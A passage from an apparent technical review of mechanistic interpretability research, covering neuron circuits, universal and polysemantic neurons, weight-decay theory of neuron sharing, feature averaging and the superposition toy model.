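The second prediction fits the evidence much better. The most direct test is Arora and colleagues' study of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Each item is a pair of sentence openings, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. For example, "The secretary near the cars" should continue with "has", and "The secretaries near the cars" with "have". The study used four sentence patterns, each with 300 pairs for choosing the neurons and another 40 for testing them. The score m measures how much the model favors the correct verb form over the incorrect one in its raw outputs, before they are converted to probabilities.

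To find a circuit, they ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on m, kept the top k and fixed all the others at their average activations. They then calculated

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit active − m with everything fixed) / (m of the full model − m with everything fixed)

A value of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's preference. A second measure, completeness, is taken with the circuit fixed and everything else active. It should be close to 0. If it isn't, neurons outside the circuit can also do the task.

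Ranking the neurons is difficult because Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons at each token position, too many to switch off one by one. The basic estimate of a neuron's effect on m multiplies the difference in its activation between the two sentences by the gradient, which is the change in m per unit of activation. This would be exact in a linear model, but in a nonlinear model the gradient changes between the two activations. Integrated gradients, a common remedy, averages the gradient over several points in between (ten in this case), but the result is noisy in deep models.

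Arora and colleagues got better rankings with RelP, which computes the gradient in a simplified copy of the model. For each input, the copy freezes the attention pattern, the divisor in each normalisation step, and the factor by which SiLU multiplies its input. A gated neuron then becomes a constant times the product of two weighted sums.

The basic estimate multiplies each sum by its gradient, which counts a product of two sums twice. If the sums are 3 and 4, their product is 12, but the estimate gives 12 for each sum, or 24 in total. RelP halves the gradient, which gives 6 for each sum and the correct total of 12. The simplified copy of the model serves only to rank the neurons, and the final test uses the original model.

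With RelP, the circuit of about 200 neurons mentioned earlier had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Many researchers replace neurons with directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to write each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The sparse autoencoder needed about as many units as the neuron circuit.

Earlier comparisons had favoured such learned directions. Arora and colleagues attribute this partly to the baseline, which treated the coordinates of the MLP's output as "neurons". These coordinates come after the second weight matrix, which mixes the neurons, so they are not a privileged basis. Circuits built from activations inside the MLP were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from its outputs. The number of available units can't explain this difference, because each block has 14,336 neurons but only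 4,096 output coordinates.

The rest of the gap came from integrated gradients. Replacing it with RelP made the neuron circuits smaller but helped the autoencoders for MLP outputs only slightly. Arora and colleagues also note that a well-known 2025 study by Ameisen and colleagues selected neurons by how strongly they fired instead of by their effect on the answer.

The results were similar in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They also held when the ranking used single sentences instead of pairs, which matters because most behaviour has no obvious counterexample to pair it with.

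In a second task, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. For Dallas, the method found 257 influential neurons. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with especially clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 made the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of the 50 questions. One group, "state", had no effect on the top answer.

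In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared 13 published transcoders with the neurons of the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they imitate. A transcoder is a network that learns to imitate an MLP block with a large dictionary of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Its units can read and write along any direction. The researchers counted a unit as a match if its input and output directions each had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

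In late layers, matching units accounted for more than half of all activations in the transcoders. In the Gemma family, this share rose from 57.9% for the 1-billion-parameter model to 82.8% for the 27-billion-parameter model. In the early layers of Gemma 3 4B, it was close to zero. A transcoder that imitates a layer made of neurons tends to recover those neurons, so the matches are evidence that the later layers compute in units of neurons, but not that each neuron has a single meaning.

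Shabalin and Piotrowski also kept only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B and added a trained linear correction. This changed the model's predictions less than transcoders did, although the neurons reproduced the layer's output less accurately.

### Whether independent training runs find the same neurons

In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting point, five of each size. For each neuron in one model, they looked for the neuron in each of the others whose activations correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens.

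With so many candidates, some neurons would correlate by chance. To correct for this, they repeated the search after randomly mixing the other models' neurons, which approximates a rotation, and subtracted this baseline from the original correlation. They called a neuron universal if the difference, averaged over the other four models, was above 0.5. For example, a neuron with an average best match of 0.8 and a baseline of 0.2 would qualify.

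In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.27%) were universal, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT2-small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow. But Pythia-160M is close to GPT2-small in size, so size can't be the whole explanation.

The few universal neurons were unusually easy to interpret. Most of them fired rarely but sometimes very strongly, as expected of a detector for a single feature. The activations of the other neurons roughly followed a bell curve. Some universal neurons responded to one word, others to a comma in the previous position or to medical text. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron fired most strongly when that letter was its own token.

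Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT2-small models through training. Between 100,000 and 300,000 steps, the share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% to 5.71%, and over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The share depends heavily on the threshold for counting a neuron as universal. At the last checkpoint, it was 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with a threshold of 0.6.

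Nandan and colleagues also set neurons to zero. Zeroing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, most of all in the first layer, but zeroing all the others changed them very little. Taken literally, this means GPT-2 can do without about 94% of its MLP neurons. A result this strong needs replication, especially because the paper also describes the non-universal neurons simply as a control group.

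Even at the loosest threshold, most neurons have no close counterpart in another run. This is consistent with the evidence for special axes, because two runs can both compute with neurons but assign features to them differently. If one model gives a feature its own neuron and another spreads it over two, a search for one-to-one matches can miss the shared feature. The low match rates are therefore evidence against a unique set of neurons, but the runs may still learn many of the same features.

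### How many meanings a neuron has

Some neurons come close to having one meaning. In OPT-66B, Voita and colleagues found 5,351 neurons that fire on nearly every occurrence of a few tokens and on almost nothing else. Each neuron's tokens are usually variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. But these neurons are only about 0.2% of the model's MLP neurons.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched more broadly with sparse probes. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's activations, and a sparse probe may use only a few neurons. If one neuron is enough to predict the property, that neuron may represent it. Gurnee and colleagues tested over 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

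Some neurons in the early layers distinguished compound words such as "social security" almost perfectly from other phrases containing either word. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases, so none was reliable alone. Adding up the activations of three of them separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else, because the three had few other triggers in common.

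The middle layers contained neurons that responded more cleanly to the general context, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. Setting one French neuron to zero in the 70-million-parameter model raised the prediction error on French text by 8% and barely affected other text. In the largest model, removing one such neuron raised the error by only 0.2%. Larger models concentrated some properties, including programming languages and facts about people, in fewer neurons, but their representation of compound words and parts of speech hardly changed with size.

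More recent work also finds neurons with several meanings. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected texts that strongly activate a neuron and had a language model list everything that might explain the activations. They then split this list into single conditions, grouped similar ones, and counted each group as one meaning. By this count, neurons in Llama 3.1 8B averaged 4.5 to 5.5 meanings, depending on the layer, and those in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B averaged between 2.2 and 2.5.

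These numbers depend on how the method splits and groups conditions. The final explanations also predicted the activations only moderately well, with average correlation scores between 0.39 and 0.52 in Llama. So the difference between the models doesn't show that Llama's neurons have twice as many meanings.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, ranked neurons by how strongly they responded to each class in a labelled dataset. In GPT-2, more than 60% of the top neurons for positive film reviews were also top neurons for negative ones. Each list contained 30% of all neurons, so chance alone would give an overlap of about 30%.

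This figure probably overstates polysemanticity. A neuron that is strongly active on all text appears on both lists without representing either class, and positive and negative reviews are related. These "neurons" are also coordinates of the residual stream, not hidden units inside an MLP.

Haider and colleagues also found that different classes tended to produce different ranges of activation in the same neuron, with limited overlap for the most responsive neurons. In a test on Llama 3.2 3B, these ranges only partly separated the classes. Silencing the 30% of neurons most active for one category of news lowered accuracy on that category by 93 percentage points and on the other categories by 66. Silencing the same neurons only within the range typical of the target category still lowered accuracy on the other categories by 48 points.

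Very specific features provide the clearest evidence against one meaning per neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases from web text. For each phrase, they found the unit that best predicted it and checked the text where that unit fired most strongly. Transcoder units fired on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while neurons did so in almost none. Neurons in Gemma 4 26B A4B did better, at 20.1%. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons but uses only some of them on each token.

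### How a task can need few neurons that have several meanings

A small circuit can consist of polysemantic neurons. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and the model performs 100 tasks, each of which uses 50 neurons, or 5% of the layer. That makes 5,000 uses in total, so the average neuron serves five tasks. A researcher who studies only one task finds a small circuit but doesn't see what its neurons do in other tasks.

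Arora and colleagues' agreement circuit appears to contain polysemantic neurons. According to automatically generated descriptions, one neuron in layer 31 responds to words such as "There" and "Here" but also to the letter G in text about train stations. A neuron in layer 19 responds to French verb forms such as "va" and "pourrait" and also to chemical production. The test sentences mention neither train stations nor chemistry, so these other responses can't affect the circuit's faithfulness.

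A gated neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and in both examples each sign has its own meaning. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat every gated neuron as two units because the two signs correspond to nearly perpendicular input directions. If we ignore the sign, we can count two meanings for a neuron even when each of its units has only one.

Finding out whether a circuit's neurons serve other tasks requires switching them off and testing the model on something else. The French neuron in the small Pythia model looks dedicated by this test, because removing it had little effect on the model's performance on other text. In Haider and colleagues' experiment, silencing 30% of a layer hurt performance on other news categories, which suggests that the categories share neurons. But it also made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text, so some of the damage may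 not come from neurons with shared meanings.

### How examples and explanations distort the count

Researchers usually interpret a neuron by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, but this can hide most of what the neuron does. One of the compound-word neurons in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model fires on many unrelated phrases. Yet in a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who read only those 20 examples would conclude that the neuron detects that fragment.

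Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the same effect with a test of how distinctive a unit's examples are. Neurons did about as well as transcoder units on examples with the strongest activations, but noticeably worse on examples from the whole range of activations. Transcoder units that matched a neuron fired only about a third as often as the neuron, on a subset of the same texts.

It isn't clear how much the weaker activations matter. Gemma still predicted fairly well when only the most active neurons remained, so some of the extra "meanings" may have little effect on what the model does. NeuronScope counts the patterns in texts that activate a neuron, which doesn't test for the effect on behaviour that Barez and colleagues' definition requires.

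A neuron can also have meanings that summary statistics don't reveal. In the sparse-probing study, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with high precision and recall on their test data. But titles accounted for fewer than half of its activations, and the rest were section headings. The test data contained so many ordinary words that the headings barely affected the score. They therefore don't claim to have proved that the French neuron has only one meaning, since it might also respond to something very rare.

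Automated explanations can report too few meanings for a neuron or too many. Most methods give each neuron a single description, which tends to hide additional meanings or blur them together. NeuronScope avoids this by keeping every plausible condition, but it can then split one broad meaning into several. For example, Gurnee and colleagues used probes to find neurons for the names of athletes in particular sports. Most of these neurons responded to anything connected with the sport, so listing names, rules and equipment separately would count one meaning as three.

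A poor description can also make an easily interpreted neuron look hard to interpret. The automatic label for one side of a neuron in layer 17 of Llama begins with "words indicating qualities or categories". When Arora and colleagues read the activating texts, they found that this side fires on plural nouns in several languages.

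## Why a network with few neurons shares them between features

The last step in the argument for readable neurons infers that if a network has few neurons, each has one meaning. The theorems about weight decay don't support this step. A ReLU neuron's penalty depends only on its strength, not on the direction of its input weights. A neuron whose weights point toward one kind of input therefore has the same penalty as an equally strong neuron whose weights point halfway between two unrelated kinds. The choice between them depends on how much each lowers the loss, and the neuron in between often lowers it more.

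A neuron can serve several functions by feeding several outputs or by responding to several unrelated inputs. Only the second kind of neuron is polysemantic, but weight decay can favour both kinds.

### One neuron for several outputs

Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues (2023), in *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks*, extended the theory of weight decay to networks with several outputs. Neuron k then has a list of output weights vₖ, one per output. Balancing the two layers works as it does for a single output, and with every neuron's input weights rescaled to length 1, the penalty becomes

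λ Σₖ ‖vₖ‖, where ‖vₖ‖ = √(vₖ₁² + vₖ₂² + …)

The penalty adds up the lengths of the neurons' output weight vectors, which favours few neurons, as an L1 penalty does. Each length is the square root of the sum of the squared output weights, so an output weight of a given size adds less to the penalty on a neuron that already feeds another output than on an unused neuron.

Suppose two neurons have the same input direction and output weights v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1). Their total penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. A single neuron with output weights (1, 1) computes the same function with a penalty of √2 ≈ 1.41. With 100 outputs, the penalty would be 100 for separate neurons and 10 for a shared one.

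Shenouda and colleagues proved that sharing also helps when two neurons' input directions are only nearly equal. If the neurons feed separate sets of outputs and their directions differ by less than some δ, deleting one and having the other feed both sets lowers the total of loss and penalty. Sharing always reduces the penalty, by λ(‖v₁‖ + ‖v₂‖ − ‖v₁ + v₂‖). It also changes the predictions slightly, because the remaining neuron doesn't fire exactly as the deleted one did. If the directions are close enough, any resulting increase in loss is smaller than the reduction in penalty.

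The theorem gives no general value for δ, which can be very small. With the output weights from the example, λ = 0.01, and a network that exactly fits 100 inputs of length 1 under the squared error, sharing reduces the penalty by about 0.006. It changes one output by at most δ on each input, which adds at most 100δ² to the loss. Sharing is therefore certain to lower the loss and penalty combined only if δ is below about 0.0077, an angle of less than half a degree. It may still lower them at wider angles, depending on the data.

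So the theorem is about neurons that detect almost the same thing. It favours one detector with many uses, such as a neuron that fires on French text and raises the scores of hundreds of French words. It gives no reason to expect one neuron to detect both French text and chess moves.

Shenouda and colleagues also tested the effect by training networks with 150 neurons and three outputs on 50 two-dimensional inputs, labelled by a random network of five neurons. They counted a neuron as active if its output weights added up to more than 0.001 in absolute value. With weight decay, five neurons were active after training, and each fed all three outputs. Without any penalty, 130 were active. An L1 penalty on individual weights left 85 active, with little sharing. However, the L1 penalty was a thousand times weaker than the weight decay, because they chose the largest value of each that still let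 the network fit the data. The target also favoured a few shared neurons, since its own five neurons presumably fed all three outputs.

Larger networks were less sparse after training. Shenouda and colleagues took two image classifiers trained with weight decay on CIFAR-10 and looked for smaller layers with nearly the same outputs. In VGG-19, they reduced the last hidden layer from 512 neurons to 99, and test accuracy only went from 93.91% to 93.90%. The sum of squared weights hardly changed either, so the wide and narrow layers had nearly the same weight decay penalty. In AlexNet, they reduced the last hidden layer from 4,096 neurons to 555, which lowered the whole network's sum of squared weights by 16%, so training had not reached the smallest possible sum. An earlier layer with 9,216 neurons shrank only to 8,208.

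### Unrelated outputs also share neurons

In *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions*, Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak (2024) proved that the outputs of a network with a single input can share neurons even if their tasks have nothing in common. They assumed that the network fits the data exactly and that weight decay doesn't penalize the biases or a straight line added to each output.

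For example, with one output, ReLU(x) fits the four points used earlier, (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), with a penalty of 1, but many other functions fit them with the same penalty. One of them joins the points with straight lines and has two kinks, at −1 and 1, each raising the slope by ½.

Adding a second output, with the values 0, 0, 1 and 1 at the same four points, breaks the tie. The straight lines for this output also have kinks at −1 and 1, where the slope rises by ½ and then falls by ½. One neuron at each kink can serve both outputs. Its output weights are (½, ½) at −1 and (½, −½) at 1, so the penalty is √½ + √½ ≈ 1.41. If the first output instead had a single kink at 0, the penalty would be 1 for each output, or 2 in total. The penalty is therefore lower when the first output has two kinks, even though one would be enough to fit its points.

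Nakhleh and colleagues proved that joining neighbouring data points with straight lines is optimal for any number of outputs. It is the only optimal solution unless the changes of slope at two neighbouring points, written as vectors with one entry per output, point in exactly the same direction. With one output, this happens whenever both changes have the same sign, so other solutions are often optimal too. With two or more outputs and random data, the probability that the directions match is zero.

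The optimal network therefore places its kinks at the data points, even if the tasks are unrelated, and every neuron can contribute to every output. Nakhleh and colleagues note that this solution is generally not the sparsest. It also matches the solution of a kernel method between the first and last data points.

There is evidence of a similar effect in networks with several inputs and many outputs. The formula for ‖vₖ‖ suggests why. Suppose a neuron's existing output weights have length 10. Giving it a weight of 1 on a new output raises the length to √101, an increase of only 0.05. If two such neurons respond in the same way, a weight of ½ on each has the same effect on the output and adds only 0.025 in total. For the new output, the penalty behaves like a squared penalty, which favours spreading the weight across neurons. A layer with many outputs can thus have few neurons while each output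 uses most of them.

### One neuron for several inputs

The same saving can appear on the input side, and there it does produce neurons that respond to unrelated things. Suppose a network has one output and two perpendicular inputs of length 1, x₁ and x₂, both labeled 1. Two neurons, one pointing at each input, fit the data with strength 1 each, for a total strength of 2. A single neuron pointing halfway between the inputs has an activation of 1/√2 on both, so it fits the data with a strength of only √2.

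*Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2022) solved the general case for perpendicular inputs. Of the networks that fit the labels exactly, the one with the smallest variation norm amounts to two neurons. One points along the sum of all inputs with positive labels, each multiplied by its label, and the other does the same for the negative labels. The network needs two because a single ReLU neuron can't raise the output for some inputs and lower it for others. The inputs in a group don't need to have anything in common besides the sign of their label.

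They also proved that gradient flow approaches this solution without weight decay if the initial weights are small enough. After the early alignment, the neurons for one sign grow before those for the other.

The proof requires at least one initial neuron with a positive output weight that fires on every positive example, and one with a negative output weight that fires on every negative example. With random initial weights, the number of neurons needed to meet this condition grows exponentially with the number of examples. Boursier and colleagues expect narrower networks to still fit the data, but with more than two directions.

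In one experiment, they drew 75 random inputs with 150 dimensions, which are nearly perpendicular to one another, and labeled them with a six-neuron network. They then trained a 200-neuron network on this data. Two directions accounted for about 80% of the variation in its input weights, so it was closer to a network with two neurons than to the six-neuron network that had produced the labels. Extra width had helped Bach and Chizat's networks recover a teacher's neurons, but those networks trained on a stream of fresh examples. With only 75 examples in 150 dimensions, a simpler network can fit the same labels.

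### Feature averaging in noisy clusters

A cluster of similar training examples is a more natural candidate for a feature than a single example. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved a corresponding result for clusters.

The data form k clusters in d dimensions, and the cluster centres are perpendicular vectors of length √d. Each example is a randomly chosen centre plus random noise of about the same length. Some clusters form the positive class and the others the negative class, and the labels identify only the class, not the cluster. The network's output weights are fixed, with half of the neurons having a positive weight and half a negative one. Gradient descent trains the input weights and biases, starting from very small values.

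With high probability, each positive neuron's weight vector is close to a multiple of the sum of all the positive cluster centres, with each centre contributing almost equally. The same holds for the negative neurons and the negative centres, and all biases stay small. Li and colleagues call this feature averaging. The network classifies almost all new examples correctly and its neurons point in only two directions, but each neuron responds to every cluster in its class.

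The way ReLU neurons learn helps explain this. At the start of training, the error is about equally large on every example, so every example on which a neuron fires pushes its input weights about equally hard, however strongly it fires. Because the noise vectors have the same length as the cluster centres, a randomly initialised neuron fires on some examples from every cluster. Training therefore pulls each positive neuron towards all the positive centres at once, even if it started closest to one of them.

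A network with one neuron per cluster exists too. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) constructs it by giving each neuron the input weights 4μ/d, where μ is its cluster's centre, and a bias of −2. At its own cluster's centre, a neuron's weighted sum plus bias is 4 − 2 = 2. At any other centre it is −2, so the ReLU outputs zero.

A network with one neuron per cluster is much harder to fool with small changes to the input than one whose neurons average over clusters. Li and colleagues' synthetic experiment had k = 10 clusters in d = 3,072 dimensions, so each centre was about 55 long. If an input starts at a positive centre, subtracting a tenth of every positive centre and adding a tenth of every negative centre makes the sums that the averaged neurons compute equal. This change has length √(d/k) ≈ 18, and going any further in the same direction flips the answer. Flipping the network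 with one neuron per cluster requires moving halfway from one centre to another, a distance of √(d/2) ≈ 39. Up to constant factors, the distances are √(d/k) for averaged neurons and √d for separate ones, so the gap widens as the number of clusters grows.

The proof makes restrictive assumptions. It requires fixed output weights, small initial weights and at least on the order of k¹⁰ dimensions, where k is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that is about ten billion dimensions. The synthetic experiment used far fewer, but its ten neurons were still about equally similar to all five centres in their own class and much less similar to the other five.

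Other work relaxes some of the assumptions. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) conjectured that feature averaging occurs when both layers learn. They trained such a network with 2,000 neurons on ten clusters, again from tiny initial weights, and the strongest neurons all pointed along the two class averages. They also report that *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* proves the network is vulnerable to small input changes for any initial weights, but does not identify the function the network learns.

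In an experiment on real images, Li and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five, so that planes, cars, birds, cats and deer shared a label. They took a network already trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its final layer with a two-layer network of 30 neurons, and trained only this new part. They defined each class's feature as the average input the new part received from that class. The neurons' weights were about equally similar to all five features in their group. But Li and colleagues averaged the weights of three neurons at a time before making this comparison, which can make monosemantic neurons look mixed, so the synthetic experiment is cleaner evidence.

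Whether a neuron that fires on planes and cats is polysemantic again depends on how we define a feature. If a feature is a property the network uses, the neuron may represent only membership in the first group, which is a single feature.

### More detailed labels can separate the features

Li and colleagues then gave the network a label for each cluster instead of each class. The new network has k outputs, and each output has its own small group of neurons. They proved that every neuron's weights in this network line up with the centre of a single cluster. Adding up the probabilities of the clusters in each class gives a two-class classifier that withstands changes of order √d.

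Detailed labels alone don't guarantee this result. Li and colleagues describe another network that predicts the clusters almost perfectly, in which each neuron points at its own centre plus the sum of all the centres in its class. This network can be fooled as easily as an averaged one. It also uses larger weights than necessary. With five clusters per class and centres of length 1, its neuron for a cluster has an activation of 2 at its own centre and 1 at the other four, so the right output leads by 1 with weights of length √8 ≈ 2.8. A neuron pointing only at its own centre gives the same lead with weights of length 1.

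The experiments agree with the theorem. When networks were trained with ten labels instead of two, each neuron matched one centre in the synthetic data, and each group of neurons matched one class in the CIFAR-10 test. Li and colleagues also trained full networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that they divided into odd and even. On both datasets, networks trained with ten labels were more robust to small, deliberately chosen changes to the images than those trained with two. This robustness is only indirect evidence about neurons, since more detailed labels could make a network more robust in other ways.

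The theorem has an important gap because it applies to a network in which each neuron can feed only one output, so outputs cannot share neurons.

A small calculation suggests that without this restriction, separate neurons can have a lower penalty than a shared one. Take two perpendicular inputs of length 1 with the targets (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let every neuron feed both outputs. Using one neuron per input gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Suppose instead that one neuron points halfway between the inputs and feeds the first output. It also raises the first output for the second input, so another neuron has to cancel this. If that neuron points at the second input, the smallest possible penalty is 2√2 ≈ 2.8, with output weights (√2, 0) for the halfway neuron and (−1, 1) for the other.

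When each neuron's input weights are scaled to length 1, no other arrangement has output weights whose lengths total less than 2. The first output on the first input and the second output on the second input must add up to 2. A neuron with output weights v adds at most ‖v‖ to this sum, and it reaches this maximum only if v is proportional to its activations on the two inputs. If the lengths total exactly 2, every neuron must reach its maximum. A neuron that fired on both inputs would then also raise both wrong outputs, and no other neuron could cancel the error, so each neuron must fire on only one input.

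### Single-frequency neurons in modular addition

Training can also produce monosemantic neurons when the features are less obvious than clusters. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) studies addition modulo a prime p. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and gives a score to each possible answer c. Each neuron has three lists of weights, u, v and w, with one weight for each possible value of a, b and c respectively. It computes (u_a + v_b)² and multiplies this by w_c.

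Any list of p numbers is a sum of waves with different frequencies. A network's margin is the smallest amount, over all pairs of numbers, by which the right answer's score exceeds the best wrong answer's. Morwani and colleagues proved that in a network with at least 4(p − 1) neurons and the largest possible margin, each neuron's three lists all follow waves of a single frequency. Networks whose neurons mix many frequencies can also give the right answer for every pair, but their margin is smaller.

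The proof first averages over all pairs of numbers. A neuron's contribution to the lead of the right answer over the average wrong answer is then proportional to

Σⱼ û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j)

where û(j) measures how much of frequency j the list u contains, and similarly for v and w. Each term is a product of three quantities, but the limit on the weights applies to the sum of their squares. Suppose a neuron has a total budget of 1 for these squares. If it spends everything on one frequency, each of the three lists gets a third, and the product is (1/3)^1.5 ≈ 0.19. If it divides the budget equally between two frequencies, the sum is 2 × (1/6)^1.5 ≈ 0.14. Splitting the weights over n frequencies divides the contribution by √n, so the best neurons use only one.

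Networks trained on modular addition use many neurons, each with one meaning. The theorem also states that every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 must appear in at least one neuron. For p = 71, there are 35 frequencies, and the smallest width the theorem covers is 280 neurons, or eight per frequency. Feature averaging instead gives few directions, each with several meanings, so a low neuron count and monosemantic neurons are separate outcomes.

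The theorem replaces ordinary weight decay with a limit on the sum of the cubes of the neurons' weight lengths, which suits neurons whose output grows with the cube of their weights. In an experiment with p = 71 and this penalty, a single frequency accounted for almost exactly 100% of each neuron's squared input weights. With ReLU and ordinary weight decay, which the proof doesn't cover, the figure was typically around 90%, so those neurons were close to monosemantic but not completely.

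Kunin and colleagues' networks also ended up with single-frequency neurons when they started from small weights, so two different accounts of training give the same result on this task. They add that researchers have found similar wave features in large language models doing arithmetic, but features in a model need not correspond to individual neurons.

Morwani and colleagues extended their result to other operations that combine two elements into a third, such as applying one reordering of five objects after another. The basic parts of these operations, called irreducible representations, take the place of frequencies. Each neuron in a largest-margin network again uses only one representation.

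In their third task, a neuron with a single job may still read several inputs. The network receives n inputs, each +1 or −1, and has to find the product of k of them. With an activation function that raises the weighted sum to the power k, every neuron in a largest-margin network gives the k relevant inputs equal weight, apart from the sign, and gives the rest zero weight. The task depends on those k inputs only through their product, so each neuron has a single job, though someone who counted each input as a feature would call it polysemantic.

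### When the bias favours one feature per neuron

Min and Vidal found that changing the activation function can switch a network from averaged neurons to separate ones. They raised the output of ReLU to a power p and divided it by ‖w‖^(p−1), so that doubling a neuron's input weights still doubles its output. For input weights of length 1, this is ReLU to the power p.

The cost of fitting several inputs with one neuron shows why the power matters. Suppose K perpendicular centres of length 1 all need an output of 1. Separate neurons cost K. A neuron pointing at their average has a weighted sum of 1/√K on each, so its activation is K^(−p/2) and it needs a strength of K^(p/2). For four centres, the costs are:

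| Power p | One averaged neuron | Four separate neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ReLU) | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |

A ReLU activation favors averaging, a square activation favors neither option, and a cubic activation favors separate neurons. The product of three quantities in modular addition has the same effect as the cubic activation.

Min and Vidal's analysis of early training, for data consisting only of the centres, points to the same conclusion. A positive neuron near the class average moves closer to it for p = 1 and away from it for p ≥ 3, because the higher power gives more influence to the examples that the neuron already matches well. In their experiment with ten clusters, the strongest neurons for p = 3 covered all ten centres. The full result for p ≥ 3 remains a conjecture. In a more realistic test, they trained networks to tell odd from even digits in MNIST, with ordinary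 initial weights and the Adam optimiser, and the neurons did not specialise in single digits for any power they tried.

In these examples, whether a ReLU network with enough neurons shares one between features depends mostly on whether the features need the same output. If they do, one neuron can serve them all more efficiently than several, and both weight decay and small initial weights favour a neuron that responds to the whole group. If the features need different outputs, a neuron that mixes them causes errors that other neurons have to correct, so separate neurons can be more efficient.

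Even in two-layer networks, therefore, having few neurons does not imply that each neuron has one meaning. But this kind of sharing explains only some polysemantic neurons. The neuron in Llama that responds to French verb forms and to chemical production combines features that presumably make different next words likely. If the layer has enough neurons to represent these features separately, weight decay alone does not clearly explain why they share one.

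## Width: when there are more features than neurons

The neuron in Llama that responds to both French verb forms and chemical production may do so because its layer has more features to represent than its 14,336 neurons. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, put the vocabularies of language models at 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and their abstract concepts in the millions, while the hidden vector has only a few thousand dimensions. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, weight decay can't give each feature its own neuron, no matter how low the penalty for that arrangement would be.

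The figure of millions is uncertain because it comes from sparse autoencoders, and researchers choose how many units these have. Shi and colleagues mention one for Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million units, of which about 12 million were ever active. They stress that such numbers describe the fitted dictionary and are not a count of the model's features.

A shortage of neurons would force features to share them, but it doesn't explain why the network's output survives the sharing. The capacity account relies on features being rare to explain this.

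### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues studied sharing in a small network that compresses a list of feature values and then restores it:

1. The input x lists the values of n features. Each value is 0 with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The chance that a feature is on is p = 1 − S.
2. A matrix W with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n, compresses the list to h = Wx. Column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i.
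3. The same matrix, transposed, restores the list with the help of a bias and a ReLU: x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).
4. Training minimises the average of Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts.

Before the bias and the ReLU, the restored value of feature i is ‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)xⱼ. The sum over all the other features is the interference, which is zero if the directions are mutually perpendicular. At most m features can have mutually perpendicular directions.

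In one experiment by Elhage and colleagues, the network had 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all features were always on, the network stored the five most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other 15. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them in overlapping directions. Overlap began among the less important features and gradually reached the most important ones. The overlapping features first formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and later more complicated arrangements.

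A version without the ReLU never stored more than five features, however rare they were. In a linear network, a feature that is on disturbs every feature it overlaps with, even if no other feature is on. The ReLU removes the disturbance when it is negative, and a slightly negative bias removes it when it is positive but small. Most of the remaining error comes from features that are on at the same time, which happens less often as features become rarer.

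### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case is the earlier code h = f₁ − f₂, which fails only when both features are on. The decoder then misses both, giving a squared error of 1 for each. If the features are independent and each is on with probability p, the expected squared error from sharing the neuron is 2p².

The alternative to sharing the dimension is to give it to f₁ and drop f₂. Shi and colleagues have the decoder always output 0 for f₂, which gives a loss of p, so sharing has a lower loss if p is below ½. But the bias in the toy model lets the decoder output f₂'s average value, p, instead. This reduces the loss from dropping f₂ to p(1 − p), so sharing has a lower loss only if p is below ⅓.

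| Chance that a feature is on | Cost of dropping one feature | Cost of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 1/10 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 1/100 | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |

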